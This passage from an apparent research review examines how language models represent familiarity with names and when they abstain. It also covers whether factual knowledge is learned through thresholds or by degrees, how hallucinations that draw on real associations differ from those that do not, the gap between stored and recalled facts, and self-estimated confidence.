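where $C$ is the earlier confidence, $T$ the cutoff and $\tau$ the softness of the boundary (the full model also adjusts for the difficulty of the question). A value of $\tau$ near zero would give a sharp switch. The fitted cutoff was 77% and $\tau$ was about 20 percentage points, so this formula predicts that GPT-4o abstains 79% of the time at a confidence of 50% and 34% of the time at 90%.

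As with the dose curve, the softness might come from averaging over questions that each have a sharp but different cutoff. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did, but most of the variation remained unexplained. The pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit where 0 means no better than predicting the average rate, was only 0.11. A graded signal with a cutoff is a reasonable first approximation to GPT-4o's behaviour, but something else must account for many individual decisions.

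### Whether the natural signal takes this route

The main objection to Brzezinka's experiment is that it shifts the hidden states at every position, including the words the model has just written. Like the steering by Ferrando and colleagues, this shift could work through pathways that an unfamiliar name does not normally use. Brzezinka accepts this and claims only that the direction can strongly change abstention, not that the model's own familiarity signal controls abstention.

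The effect of an intervention can depend heavily on how many layers and positions it covers. Che and Li tested a direction for refusing instructions, which is a different behaviour from abstaining. Setting the direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusal by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered refusal by 45.

A stronger test would change familiarity only at the end of the question, set it to values that other names naturally produce, and be run on athletes who were not used to compute the direction. It would also have to show that familiarity affects the reply through the later abstention signal. If changing familiarity at layer 30 alters the abstention signal at layer 44, and holding the later signal fixed prevents the reply from changing, the two stages are connected as the view requires.

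Kumaran and colleagues tried to trace such a route in Gemma 3 27B by steering its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered hardest towards low confidence and 7% of the time when steered hardest towards high confidence, although the added vectors were at most 6% as long as the hidden state. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

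This division is less informative than it looks. Their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, which is close to the outcome they want to explain. They also built the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly favored answering over abstaining with questions where it did so only weakly. The direction may therefore act partly on the decision to abstain, not only on a confidence signal that comes before it.

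Che and Li used a more direct test, called downstream rescue. They changed the hidden states for unknown entities in an early layer to look more like those for known ones, which altered how often the model abstained. Then they left that change in place and restored the original value along the known-unknown direction at layer 15. If the early change works through this direction, restoring that value should undo most of the effect on abstention.

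Restoring the familiarity direction undid 26% of the effect on abstention in Llama 3.1 8B and 9% in Gemma 2 2B. The same test on features for subject-verb agreement undid 88%, so the method can detect a route that a model uses. Most of the effect on abstention seems to have bypassed the restored direction, though later layers may also have compensated for the restoration. A graded familiarity signal could still feed the decision if it is spread over several directions or tokens, but a single direction at the name's last token is unlikely to carry most of it in these two models. Gemma-4 might be different, and restoring familiarity at layer 30 after a similar early change would test this.

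## Is knowledge of rare entities stored all at once or by degrees?

The two-stage view places a cutoff in the decision to answer, but there could also be an earlier cutoff in what the model learns. Suppose the model learns nothing usable about a lower-league footballer until his name has appeared often enough in training, and then learns nearly everything. The model would have no half-known players, so a familiarity signal that perfectly tracked its knowledge would take only two values.

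Experiments with invented people show almost exactly this pattern, while studies of real training text show a much smoother rise. Both results can be right if the threshold applies to each fact rather than to the whole person.

### Biographies learned in a jump

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mixture of web text and biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, all chosen at random, so a model had to remember them to do better than guessing.

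A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of its training text. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn stayed near zero accuracy up to 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Accuracy jumped in the same way when the share of biographies stayed fixed and the model was made larger.

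Longer training hardly helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues kept training the smaller model until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. The threshold therefore depends on how much of the training text a fact takes up, not on a fixed number of mentions.

The threshold can be sharp. Discarding some of the people while keeping the total share of biographies the same makes each remaining biography appear more often. Keeping 56% of the people raised the larger model's accuracy from near zero to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero, even though each biography was only about 10% rarer than at 56%.

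Unlike the jump in Orhan's sentence-completion test, this one probably doesn't come from a strict test. Gu and colleagues saw the same transition in the loss, which should also reflect partial learning.

### Why a model might not store a fact

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to competition for limited capacity. Training rewards a model for predicting all of its text, so capacity used to store a fact about one person can't be used for patterns that help predict the rest of the text.

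Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the training text, $p$ the frequency of one fact within them, and $M$ the model's capacity. Spending one more unit of capacity on facts lowers the average loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, spending that unit on web text lowers the average loss by $(1-r)\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. An ideal learner starts to store the facts only when

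$$rp > (1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The left side is the same for every fact, because all of them appear equally often. Below the threshold, no fact is worth its capacity. Above it, any extra capacity goes to facts until the model has stored them all. When biographies are a small part of the text, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is

$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

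To test this, the researchers trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies. The loss on web text implied an exponent of 1.28, and the measured exponent was 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Their evidence from real facts is weaker. In three families of open models, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy at lower levels of popularity. But if accuracy rose smoothly with popularity, it would also cross 60% at a lower level in a better model, so this result doesn't require a threshold.

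Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less obvious in real data. Facts vary in difficulty and may have different thresholds, so a large collection of them would not appear all at once. They still expect each fact to have a threshold.

### A plateau before any knowledge

A jump can also occur during training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on invented biographies. The model quickly learned which answers were common overall. Its performance then stopped improving for a period almost proportional to the number of people in the biographies. Only after that did it begin to learn facts about individuals.

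During this plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place where the answer begins. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

This threshold is the point at which the model became able to learn facts about anyone. After that, its knowledge of individuals built up gradually. A large model presumably develops the same mechanisms early in training, so the plateau can't explain why it learns about one lower-league player and not another.

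The plateau does help explain hallucination. Before the model knew any individuals, it predicted each answer for an unfamiliar person in proportion to how common that answer was overall, which is the best possible guess. When it began to learn about individuals, it became overconfident about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its confidence partly reflected familiarity. But Zucchet and colleagues report this difference for the two groups as a whole, which leaves open whether confidence varies with the degree of familiarity.

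### Small gains that fade

Learning looks much more gradual at the level of individual encounters with a fact. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about fictional subjects into the training data of OLMo 7B. In one version, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Every encounter raised the probability of the correct words. That probability then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, with each tenfold increase in elapsed steps removing about the same share of the original gain.

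Gradual learning of this kind can still produce a threshold. If the model sees a fact again before the last gain has faded, the gains add up until the correct answer becomes the most probable one. When the fact appears too rarely, each gain disappears before the next encounter. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". They estimated it by extending the fitted forgetting curve until none of the gain remained, so it is a hypothesis rather than a direct observation.

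Forgetting could explain why 3,000 encounters were not enough in the biography experiment, although Gu and colleagues attribute this to capacity. If capacity is the cause, the threshold should depend on the model's size as the formula describes. Forgetting should make the threshold depend on how developers train the model as well, and Chang and colleagues found that models forgot faster when each training step used a smaller batch of text.

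Other evidence suggests that ordinary questions miss some of what models learn. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that the facts models learned fastest in later training tended to be those they already held but could not reliably produce.

### Recall in real training text

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential 2023 papers on popularity and recall. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues found that what models remember from training is reliable only for popular entities.

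Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, examined 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in OLMo 7B's training text that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The probability of correct recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93.

They also looked for the single cutoff in each language that best predicted which facts the model would recall. In English it was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. Always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate, because the model recalled about 80% of the English facts. Only seven of the errors were facts below the cutoff that the model recalled, and the other 200 or so were facts above it that the model failed to recall.

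The best cutoffs in the other languages were right for 60% to 84% of facts. They were least accurate in languages that share an alphabet with English, probably because the model could sometimes recall a fact that appeared mainly in its English training data. Counting only Polish mentions of a Polish athlete might similarly underestimate how much a model's training data says about him.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 26% to 33% on facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times and 79% to 89% on more frequent ones. The researchers chose to describe recall with a smooth curve instead of a step, partly because models can guess from related facts. If $x$ is the number of appearances, the fitted curve is

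$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is larger for models that learn more from each appearance. For the best model, with $\alpha = 0.12$, the curve predicts 62% accuracy at 1,000 appearances and 71% at 10,000. The model's actual accuracy on facts with at least 1,024 appearances was 85%. Recall evidently rises faster than this curve allows, but accuracy for such broad groups can't show whether individual facts appear in a jump.

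Frequency only partly explains which facts a model recalls. In the *LMEnt* models, the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted recall better than Wikipedia page views did. Yet between checkpoints, the largest model learned some facts whose subject and answer appeared together at most ten times, and forgot some whose subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times. For very frequent facts, correct answers were more common when the text named both entities instead of using a phrase such as "the team".

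A model can even lose a well-known fact during training. *LensLapse* (2026) follows three small models as they learn to complete a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The two smallest never rank "Paris" first. The third, with 160 million parameters, ranks it first by step 32,000, but by step 143,000 "Paris" has fallen to third place with a probability of 2.2%. Counting a fact as learned when the correct answer ranks first reduces a changing probability to a yes or no.

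### Papers that a model half remembers

Academic references are useful for studying partial knowledge because each has several details that researchers can check separately. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

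For the real papers, Niimi measured how closely the model's reference resembled the correct one and reports two breakpoints. At about 90 citations, the model supposedly begins to shift from inventing references to recalling them. Beyond 1,248 citations, it reproduces them almost word for word.

Neither figure is good evidence of a threshold. The figure of 90 is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, and every such curve has a midpoint. This one is very gradual, rising from 10% to 90% of its height between about 1 citation and about 6,000. Niimi read the figure of 1,248 off the data, as the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references. The model still made serious errors in its references to some papers with many more citations, including a made-up title for one with 19,612.

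Titles and first authors in the references became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until about 1,000 citations. Among the partly correct references, the number of correct details had a rank correlation of 0.67 with citation count. A moderately cited paper was therefore often partly known, with some details right and others wrong.

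The year of publication showed no relationship with citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was most active. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for recent papers and gave 2023 as the example year. In four wrong references that Niimi compares with the real papers, the model gave the year as 2023, but the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern across 38 models and 24 topics. As models got smaller, they produced fewer correct references and more invented ones, and models of every size produced some that were partly correct. The researchers call this transition "gradual rather than binary". Llama's 405-billion-parameter model got 72% of its references fully right, compared with 63% for the 70-billion model and 30% for the 8-billion one.

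Their explanation nevertheless starts from a threshold. A model has to store many facts in overlapping form, which creates interference. It recalls a fact only if the fact's signal, which grows with its frequency in training, exceeds that interference. Larger models have less interference, so they recall more facts, and because facts differ greatly in frequency, the total rises smoothly with model size. The S-shaped curve they fit shows that gradual results are compatible with sharp thresholds, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove this mechanism.

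### Ten facts about one person

Suppose, for example, that there are ten facts about a footballer, each of which a model has either stored or not. It stores the first once his name has been mentioned 10 times, and the others, one at a time, at 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 mentions.

| Mentions of the footballer | Facts the model holds |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 |
| 300 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 8 |

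Every tenfold increase in mentions adds three facts. The model's knowledge of the footballer is graded, although each fact has a sharp threshold.

The facts could need different numbers of mentions simply because texts repeat some more often than others. Suppose that the model has to read any fact 100 times. If half of all mentions include the player's club, it learns the club after 200 mentions. If only one in 50 includes his birthplace, it learns that after 5,000. (These counts hold for one model and one training text, since the threshold depends on frequency rather than on the count itself.)

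This also explains why the invented biographies produced a clear jump. Every biography contained all five attributes, so the model read each one equally often. If the ten facts in the example all had thresholds between 90 and 110 mentions, the footballer would also go from almost unknown to almost fully known over that range.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a case of partial knowledge. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified Hackergame as a hacking contest at a Chinese university, but the challenge names it gave were made up. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest. The contest's existence was evidently easier to learn than its details.

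The example also shows how a yes-or-no label can hide differences in knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues' rule would discard the footballer between 10 and 19 mentions, when the model holds one fact, and label him as known from 20 onwards. He would have the same label at 30 mentions as at 10,000.

However, graded knowledge doesn't guarantee a graded familiarity signal. A mechanism that only detected whether the model had stored anything about the footballer would switch on at ten mentions and stay on.

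### Measurements that would test this account

The most basic test would plot, for each fact separately, the probability the model gives the correct answer against the number of times it had read the fact in training. On the ten-fact account, each line would stay flat and then jump, at a different point for each fact. If the probability climbs steadily instead, knowledge of single facts is graded too, and any jump in the answers comes from the model choosing the most probable one. *LMEnt* makes this test feasible with its marked text and about 4,000 checkpoints.

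Another test would be to take entities of intermediate frequency and count how many of ten facts the model can produce about each, using several helpful prompts per fact. If the model learns about an entity all at once, most entities should score close to zero or ten. If it learns fact by fact, many should score in between, and it should usually learn the facts repeated most often in the training text first.

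A controlled version could reuse the invented biographies but vary how often each attribute appears. For example, the birth city could appear every time and the employer in one biography out of 50. The model should then learn about each person in steps, and researchers could measure the familiarity signal for each name at every checkpoint. If the signal rises with each new fact, it tracks how much the model has learned. If it rises once and then stays level, the binary view would be right about the signal even though the knowledge is graded.

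## Does familiarity track what the model can say correctly?

A name could be very familiar to a model that gets most facts about the person wrong. Familiarity and correct answering would then be separate quantities, and one could be graded while the other was binary. The binary, graded and two-stage views all assume instead that a model has one signal for each name that reflects how well it can answer questions about that person.

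### Famous athletes, wrong answers

Brzezinka's first Bielik study measured both familiarity and correctness on the same names. It tested four Bielik models on athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Dispersion, the spread of activity over an MLP layer, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and at every model size.

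A probe trained on one group also worked on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. The largest drops involved cities, where the question began with "what" instead of "who". When the question was the same for writers and cities, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. The models therefore seem to represent familiarity in much the same way for people and places.

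To measure correctness, Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each famous athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. An athlete counted as correct only if all five answers passed. A more lenient rubric allowed harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, but still required the right identity and sport and rejected major invented achievements.

| Bielik model | Famous vs invented athletes (AUROC) | Fully correct, strict judge | Fully correct, lenient rubric |
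|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates the names almost as well as the largest, but under the strict judge it described no famous athlete correctly five times. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are distinct and grow differently with model size.

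The table alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because AUROC soon reaches a ceiling when famous names are compared with invented ones. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, moving their centres from four to eight standard deviations apart raises the AUROC only from 0.998 to 1.000. As Brzezinka acknowledges, familiarity could therefore keep growing with model size while the AUROC barely changes.

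The strict count also exaggerates how steeply correctness rises, because a single bad answer disqualifies an athlete. If all the athletes were equally difficult, models that answered correctly 54%, 75% and 85% of the time would get every answer right for about 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. The strict judge could also reject truncated answers, and the scoring counted unreadable verdicts as failures, so some failures were not factual errors.

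A better test is whether familiarity predicts which famous athletes a single model describes correctly. In the 11B model, dispersion separated the 33 athletes whose descriptions passed the lenient rubric from the other nine with an AUROC of only 0.68. The AUROC was 0.75 for both the 4.5B and 7B models. These results are weak evidence that familiarity predicts correctness at all among famous athletes, because they come from the best of dozens of layers. Choosing the best layer gives about 0.65 on average even with randomly shuffled labels and twice as many names.

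Probes trained to predict correctness gave inconsistent results. One scored 0.93 in the 11B model, but the probe in the 7B model scored 0.71, below the 0.82 that a probe reached on shuffled labels. The hidden states may contain some information about correctness, but 42 athletes are too few to establish this.

This seems to conflict with KEEN, whose scores track the share of questions a model answers correctly, and with the later Brzezinka study, in which familiarity helped predict errors. But those studies compared entities across a wide range of popularity. Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly about Lewandowski and two of ten about a lower-league player. Ranking all 20 answers by the familiarity of the name predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, because most of the correct answers are about Lewandowski. Within each player's ten answers, the AUROC is 0.5, because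 the name is equally familiar in all of them.

Familiarity can therefore track how much a model gets right about an entity on average without indicating which answers are right. Results from the two Gemma-4 models fit this. Under the strict judge, one described only three of the famous Polish athletes correctly and the other only seven. Dispersion separated famous from invented names less well for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87) than for cities and writers (0.92 or above).

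Agreement between the five sampled answers seemed to predict correctness better than dispersion did, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger Bielik models. But those scores include the obscure and invented athletes, so they may partly reflect how well agreement separates famous athletes from the rest. The dispersion scores of 0.68 and 0.75 cover only famous athletes, which is a harder test.

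Familiarity also had almost no effect on whether Bielik answered. In 2,520 answers about athletes, the four Bielik models abstained twice and hedged once. One third of the answers were about people who do not exist, and only one of those was an abstention. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstaining, although Gemma-4 12B often abstained under the same instruction.

### Real associations, wrong facts

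A familiar name can lead to a wrong answer through the same process that produces right ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near Chicago in training text, so the model uses a real association to answer the wrong question. The paper calls this an associated hallucination. If the model says that the unfamiliar Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the hallucination is unassociated, because the model has no such association to use.

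To tell the two apart, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. Llama answered 3,506 of them correctly. The researchers then blocked attention from the tokens of the name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log\frac{Q_t}{M_t}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

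where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking and $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if blocking the name changes nothing and largest if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as the cutoff. They classified wrong answers above it as associated (1,406 in Llama) and the rest as unassociated (7,381). Divergence is continuous, so a wrong answer just below their chosen cutoff counts as unassociated even though it may depend on the name more than many correct answers do.

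Next, Cheang and colleagues tested how well several measures could separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Measure | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
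| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every measure detects unassociated hallucinations fairly well and associated ones poorly. In Llama, scores range from 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. The hidden states at the name, the kind KEEN uses, do little better than chance on associated hallucinations, even though the question format should help them. In "The name of the father of X is", the relation comes before the name, so the hidden states at the name can already reflect the relation.

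Part of the gap follows from how the researchers sorted the answers. Every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that flags answers with little dependence on the name would do no better than roughly chance on them, whatever else the model represents. Measures not used in the sorting are better evidence. The hidden states at the name had about the same length for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but were up to 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations. At the last token, the hidden states for associated hallucinations and correct answers overlapped almost completely in a late layer.

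The overlap isn't total, since a probe on Llama's last token still scored 0.69, with little variation between runs. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar score, 0.73, for the feature that best separated right from wrong answers. Hidden states evidently contain a weak signal of correctness, but it is much weaker than the signal of whether the model is drawing on associations with the name.

The success in detecting unassociated hallucinations may also reflect how popular the people are. For the least popular people, Llama's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated hallucinations and 94% unassociated ones. For the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. A detector that only recognised obscure people would therefore do well on unassociated hallucinations, and popularity alone reaches 0.87 in Llama. Such a detector could still miss the 34% of answers about popular people that were unassociated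 hallucinations, such as a made-up name for a celebrity's mother. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular people would show whether these errors can also be detected from the hidden states.

The balance between the two kinds of wrong answer probably depends on the questions. Even among the most popular people, only 29% of the wrong answers were associated hallucinations. A question about a footballer's titles might produce more associated hallucinations than one about someone's mother, because it has many more familiar wrong answers to compete with the right one.

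### Learning to abstain on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to abstain on these errors. They trained one version of Llama to abstain on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They trained another version the same way, but with associated hallucinations. They then tested both versions on 200 new questions of each kind.

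| Training examples for abstention | Abstains on unassociated | Abstains on associated | Abstains on previously correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

The first version abstained on 82% of new unassociated hallucinations. But it abstained about as often on questions it had previously answered correctly as on those that had led to associated hallucinations. It had apparently learned to abstain when an answer drew little on the name.

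After training on associated hallucinations, the model still abstained on only 33% of new ones. The researchers attribute this to the hidden states of associated hallucinations, which vary and give the model no shared pattern to learn. The training was a single pass over 2,000 examples, so more might work better, although the same amount was enough for unassociated hallucinations.

### Facts the model stores but does not recall

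A model can also give a wrong answer about a familiar name when it has stored the right one. To measure how often this happens, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking each model every question eight times. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to found the Scottish band Love and Money. It counts as encoded if the model answers correctly in either of two tasks that supply the original passage up to his name. The model has to answer all four short questions correctly for the fact to count as known. These ask who the bassist was or which band he formed.

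GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were frontier models when the study appeared in February 2026, encoded 95% and 98% of the facts. But when they had to answer immediately, GPT-5 could not recall 34% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26%. Models trained to think, which means generating intermediate text before the answer, recovered 40% to 65% of such facts when allowed to do so. Thinking helped with at most 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded.

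Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how they are defined. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks independently, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time. That would look like a large recall problem even though no task was harder than another. Real results for the same fact are far from independent, so the true effect is smaller.

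Even in a less demanding comparison, GPT-5 failed some questions about facts it had encoded. When the questions followed the order of the original text, such as asking who the bassist was, it passed both versions for 83% of encoded facts, which means it failed at least one version for about one fact in six. When the questions reversed that order, such as asking which band he formed, it passed both versions for 74%.

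A page's popularity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63% of those from the obscure ones. Thinking raised recall by about 11 percentage points for the popular pages and 20 for the obscure ones.

Small models, by contrast, often fail to store the fact at all. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. The storage thresholds found in experiments with invented biographies are therefore most relevant to small models or to facts much rarer than those tested here. In the largest models, a rare Wikipedia fact is usually stored but harder to retrieve. Even for the most viewed pages, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 15% of the facts it had stored, so familiarity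 with a subject doesn't guarantee that the model will recall a stored fact about it.

### Words that come out with a first letter

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, studied a similar gap between what a model stores and what it can produce, using ordinary words. They gave six open models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for the word. A model failed on a word if the word appeared in none of its 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones.

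In a multiple-choice test, the models still recognised most of these words (92% of the English ones and 83% of the Chinese ones, among failures with a clear result). But a model can pass such a test by working out which option fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a wrong one that also roughly fitted, the models consistently chose it in 28% to 41% of cases. Recognition alone therefore overstates what the models have stored.

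The main experiment didn't rely on multiple choice. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was given a definition of "unilateralism" and answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When the prompt added that the word begins with "u", the model answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It never gave that answer in 20 further attempts without the letter, or when the prompt gave a wrong letter.

Few cases were that clear, but the hint had a large effect overall. In the English cases where the model had failed, 20 more attempts without help produced the word at least once in 11% of cases. With the first letter given, 20 attempts did so in 62%, an increase of 50 points. With a wrong first letter, the figure was 5%. In Chinese, where the hint was the first character, the increase was 30 points.

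The first-letter hint might help a model retrieve the word, or it might help the model search through words that start with that letter until one fits. Xia and colleagues could not separate these explanations. But the models almost never produced an invented word when given its first letter, so the hint seems to work only for words that a model has stored.

They describe availability as graded, partly because the first letter also helped with words the models had failed to recognise. Given that letter, the models produced 49% of the unrecognised English words and 63% of the recognised ones. But a mixture of fully available and fully unavailable words could produce the same averages. Counting how many of the 20 attempts succeed for each word would be a better test, because graded availability should give many words an intermediate success rate.

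This study applies to entities only by analogy. The researchers excluded proper names, partly because people recall them differently from other words. Their task also resembles producing a name from a description, whereas familiarity concerns a name the model has already received. The cue may not work for facts, since the same test on 300 facts that were not about words brought out only 2% of the answers.

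### How many quantities the evidence requires

A single value for each name can't explain these results, because a model may recall one fact about a person and fail on another. Explaining them requires at least two quantities inside the model, the familiarity of a name and the strength of its association with each possible answer. A footballer, for example, has one level of familiarity but separate association strengths for his club, his birthplace and every title he might have won.

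A single quantity may account for both storage and recall. Suppose a model recalls a fact when the fact's strength plus the help from the context exceeds 10. A short question adds 2, thinking adds 5 and the original passage adds 8.

| Strength of the fact | Short question | With thinking | With the original passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | recalled | recalled | recalled |
| 6 | not recalled | recalled | recalled |
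| 3 | not recalled | not recalled | recalled |
| 1 | not recalled | not recalled | not recalled |

Calderon and colleagues would call the first fact known, the next two encoded but not directly known, and the last not encoded. If this account is right, a model should almost never recall a fact when asked a short question but fail to recall it when given the original passage. They found this pattern for fewer than 0.5% of facts in every model. However, their definitions would make it rare even if the account were wrong, because the test for knowing is much stricter than the test for encoding.

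The same account can explain associated hallucinations. If a false association has a strength of 9 and the true fact a strength of 6, a short question brings out the false one. But help can't really add the same amount to every fact, because a first letter helps a lot with words and hardly at all with other facts. Thinking can also make a model miss a fact it would otherwise have recalled.

Familiarity is probably graded, at least in the models where Brzezinka found that it rises with popularity. Association strength also seems to be graded, since some facts need more help than others. Storage could still have a threshold, because a fact could require a minimum amount of training before it is stored and then vary in how easily the model recalls it. The labels "encoded" and "known" are binary only because the researchers split the share of right answers at 0.5. Their main findings held at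 other cutoffs, including one that required nearly every answer to be right.

Correctness depends on the world as well as the model. The association between Obama and Chicago can be equally strong whether the question is where he once worked or where he was born, though Chicago is correct only for the first. The model can have a reliable internal sign of correctness only if something else distinguishes the two cases, such as a competing association with Honolulu.

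### A familiar name with a missing fact

The false claim that Lewandowski won a world championship is difficult for all three views. If the signal is binary, it marks his name as known and lets the answer through. If it is graded, his name is near the top of the scale, so a cutoff strict enough to block this answer would also block almost all true answers about less famous people.

A separate decision about whether to answer doesn't solve the problem if it depends mainly on familiarity. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a famous name strengthens the "known" features that suppress abstention, and a plausible but false title makes the model even more likely to answer. Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy is consistent with this.

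Each view therefore needs another signal that depends on the particular question. The strength of the association behind an answer could help when the model has learned nothing relevant. If it has never learned the name of Lewandowski's mother, it may guess a common Polish name, and the weak link between that name and Lewandowski could reveal the error. The invented championship is harder to detect because footballers and titles often appear together in training text, so the associations behind the false answer may be as strong as those behind a true one.

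## Does the model's confidence show that it knows what it knows?

A model's confidence in a particular answer could provide information that familiarity with a name does not. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in its answers to a set of questions about footballers and gets 70% of them right. Its confidence is then calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of answers that are right. Calibration alone doesn't show that the model knows what it knows, or whether the signal behind its confidence is binary or graded.

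### Training a model to predict its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They first had each model answer every trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They read the estimate from an extra output added to the model, at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer.

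On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and separated the questions it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. The estimates also changed with new information. The model's estimate was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

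The estimates often transferred poorly to other kinds of task. The table gives the largest model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on every listed task except school maths.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
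| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

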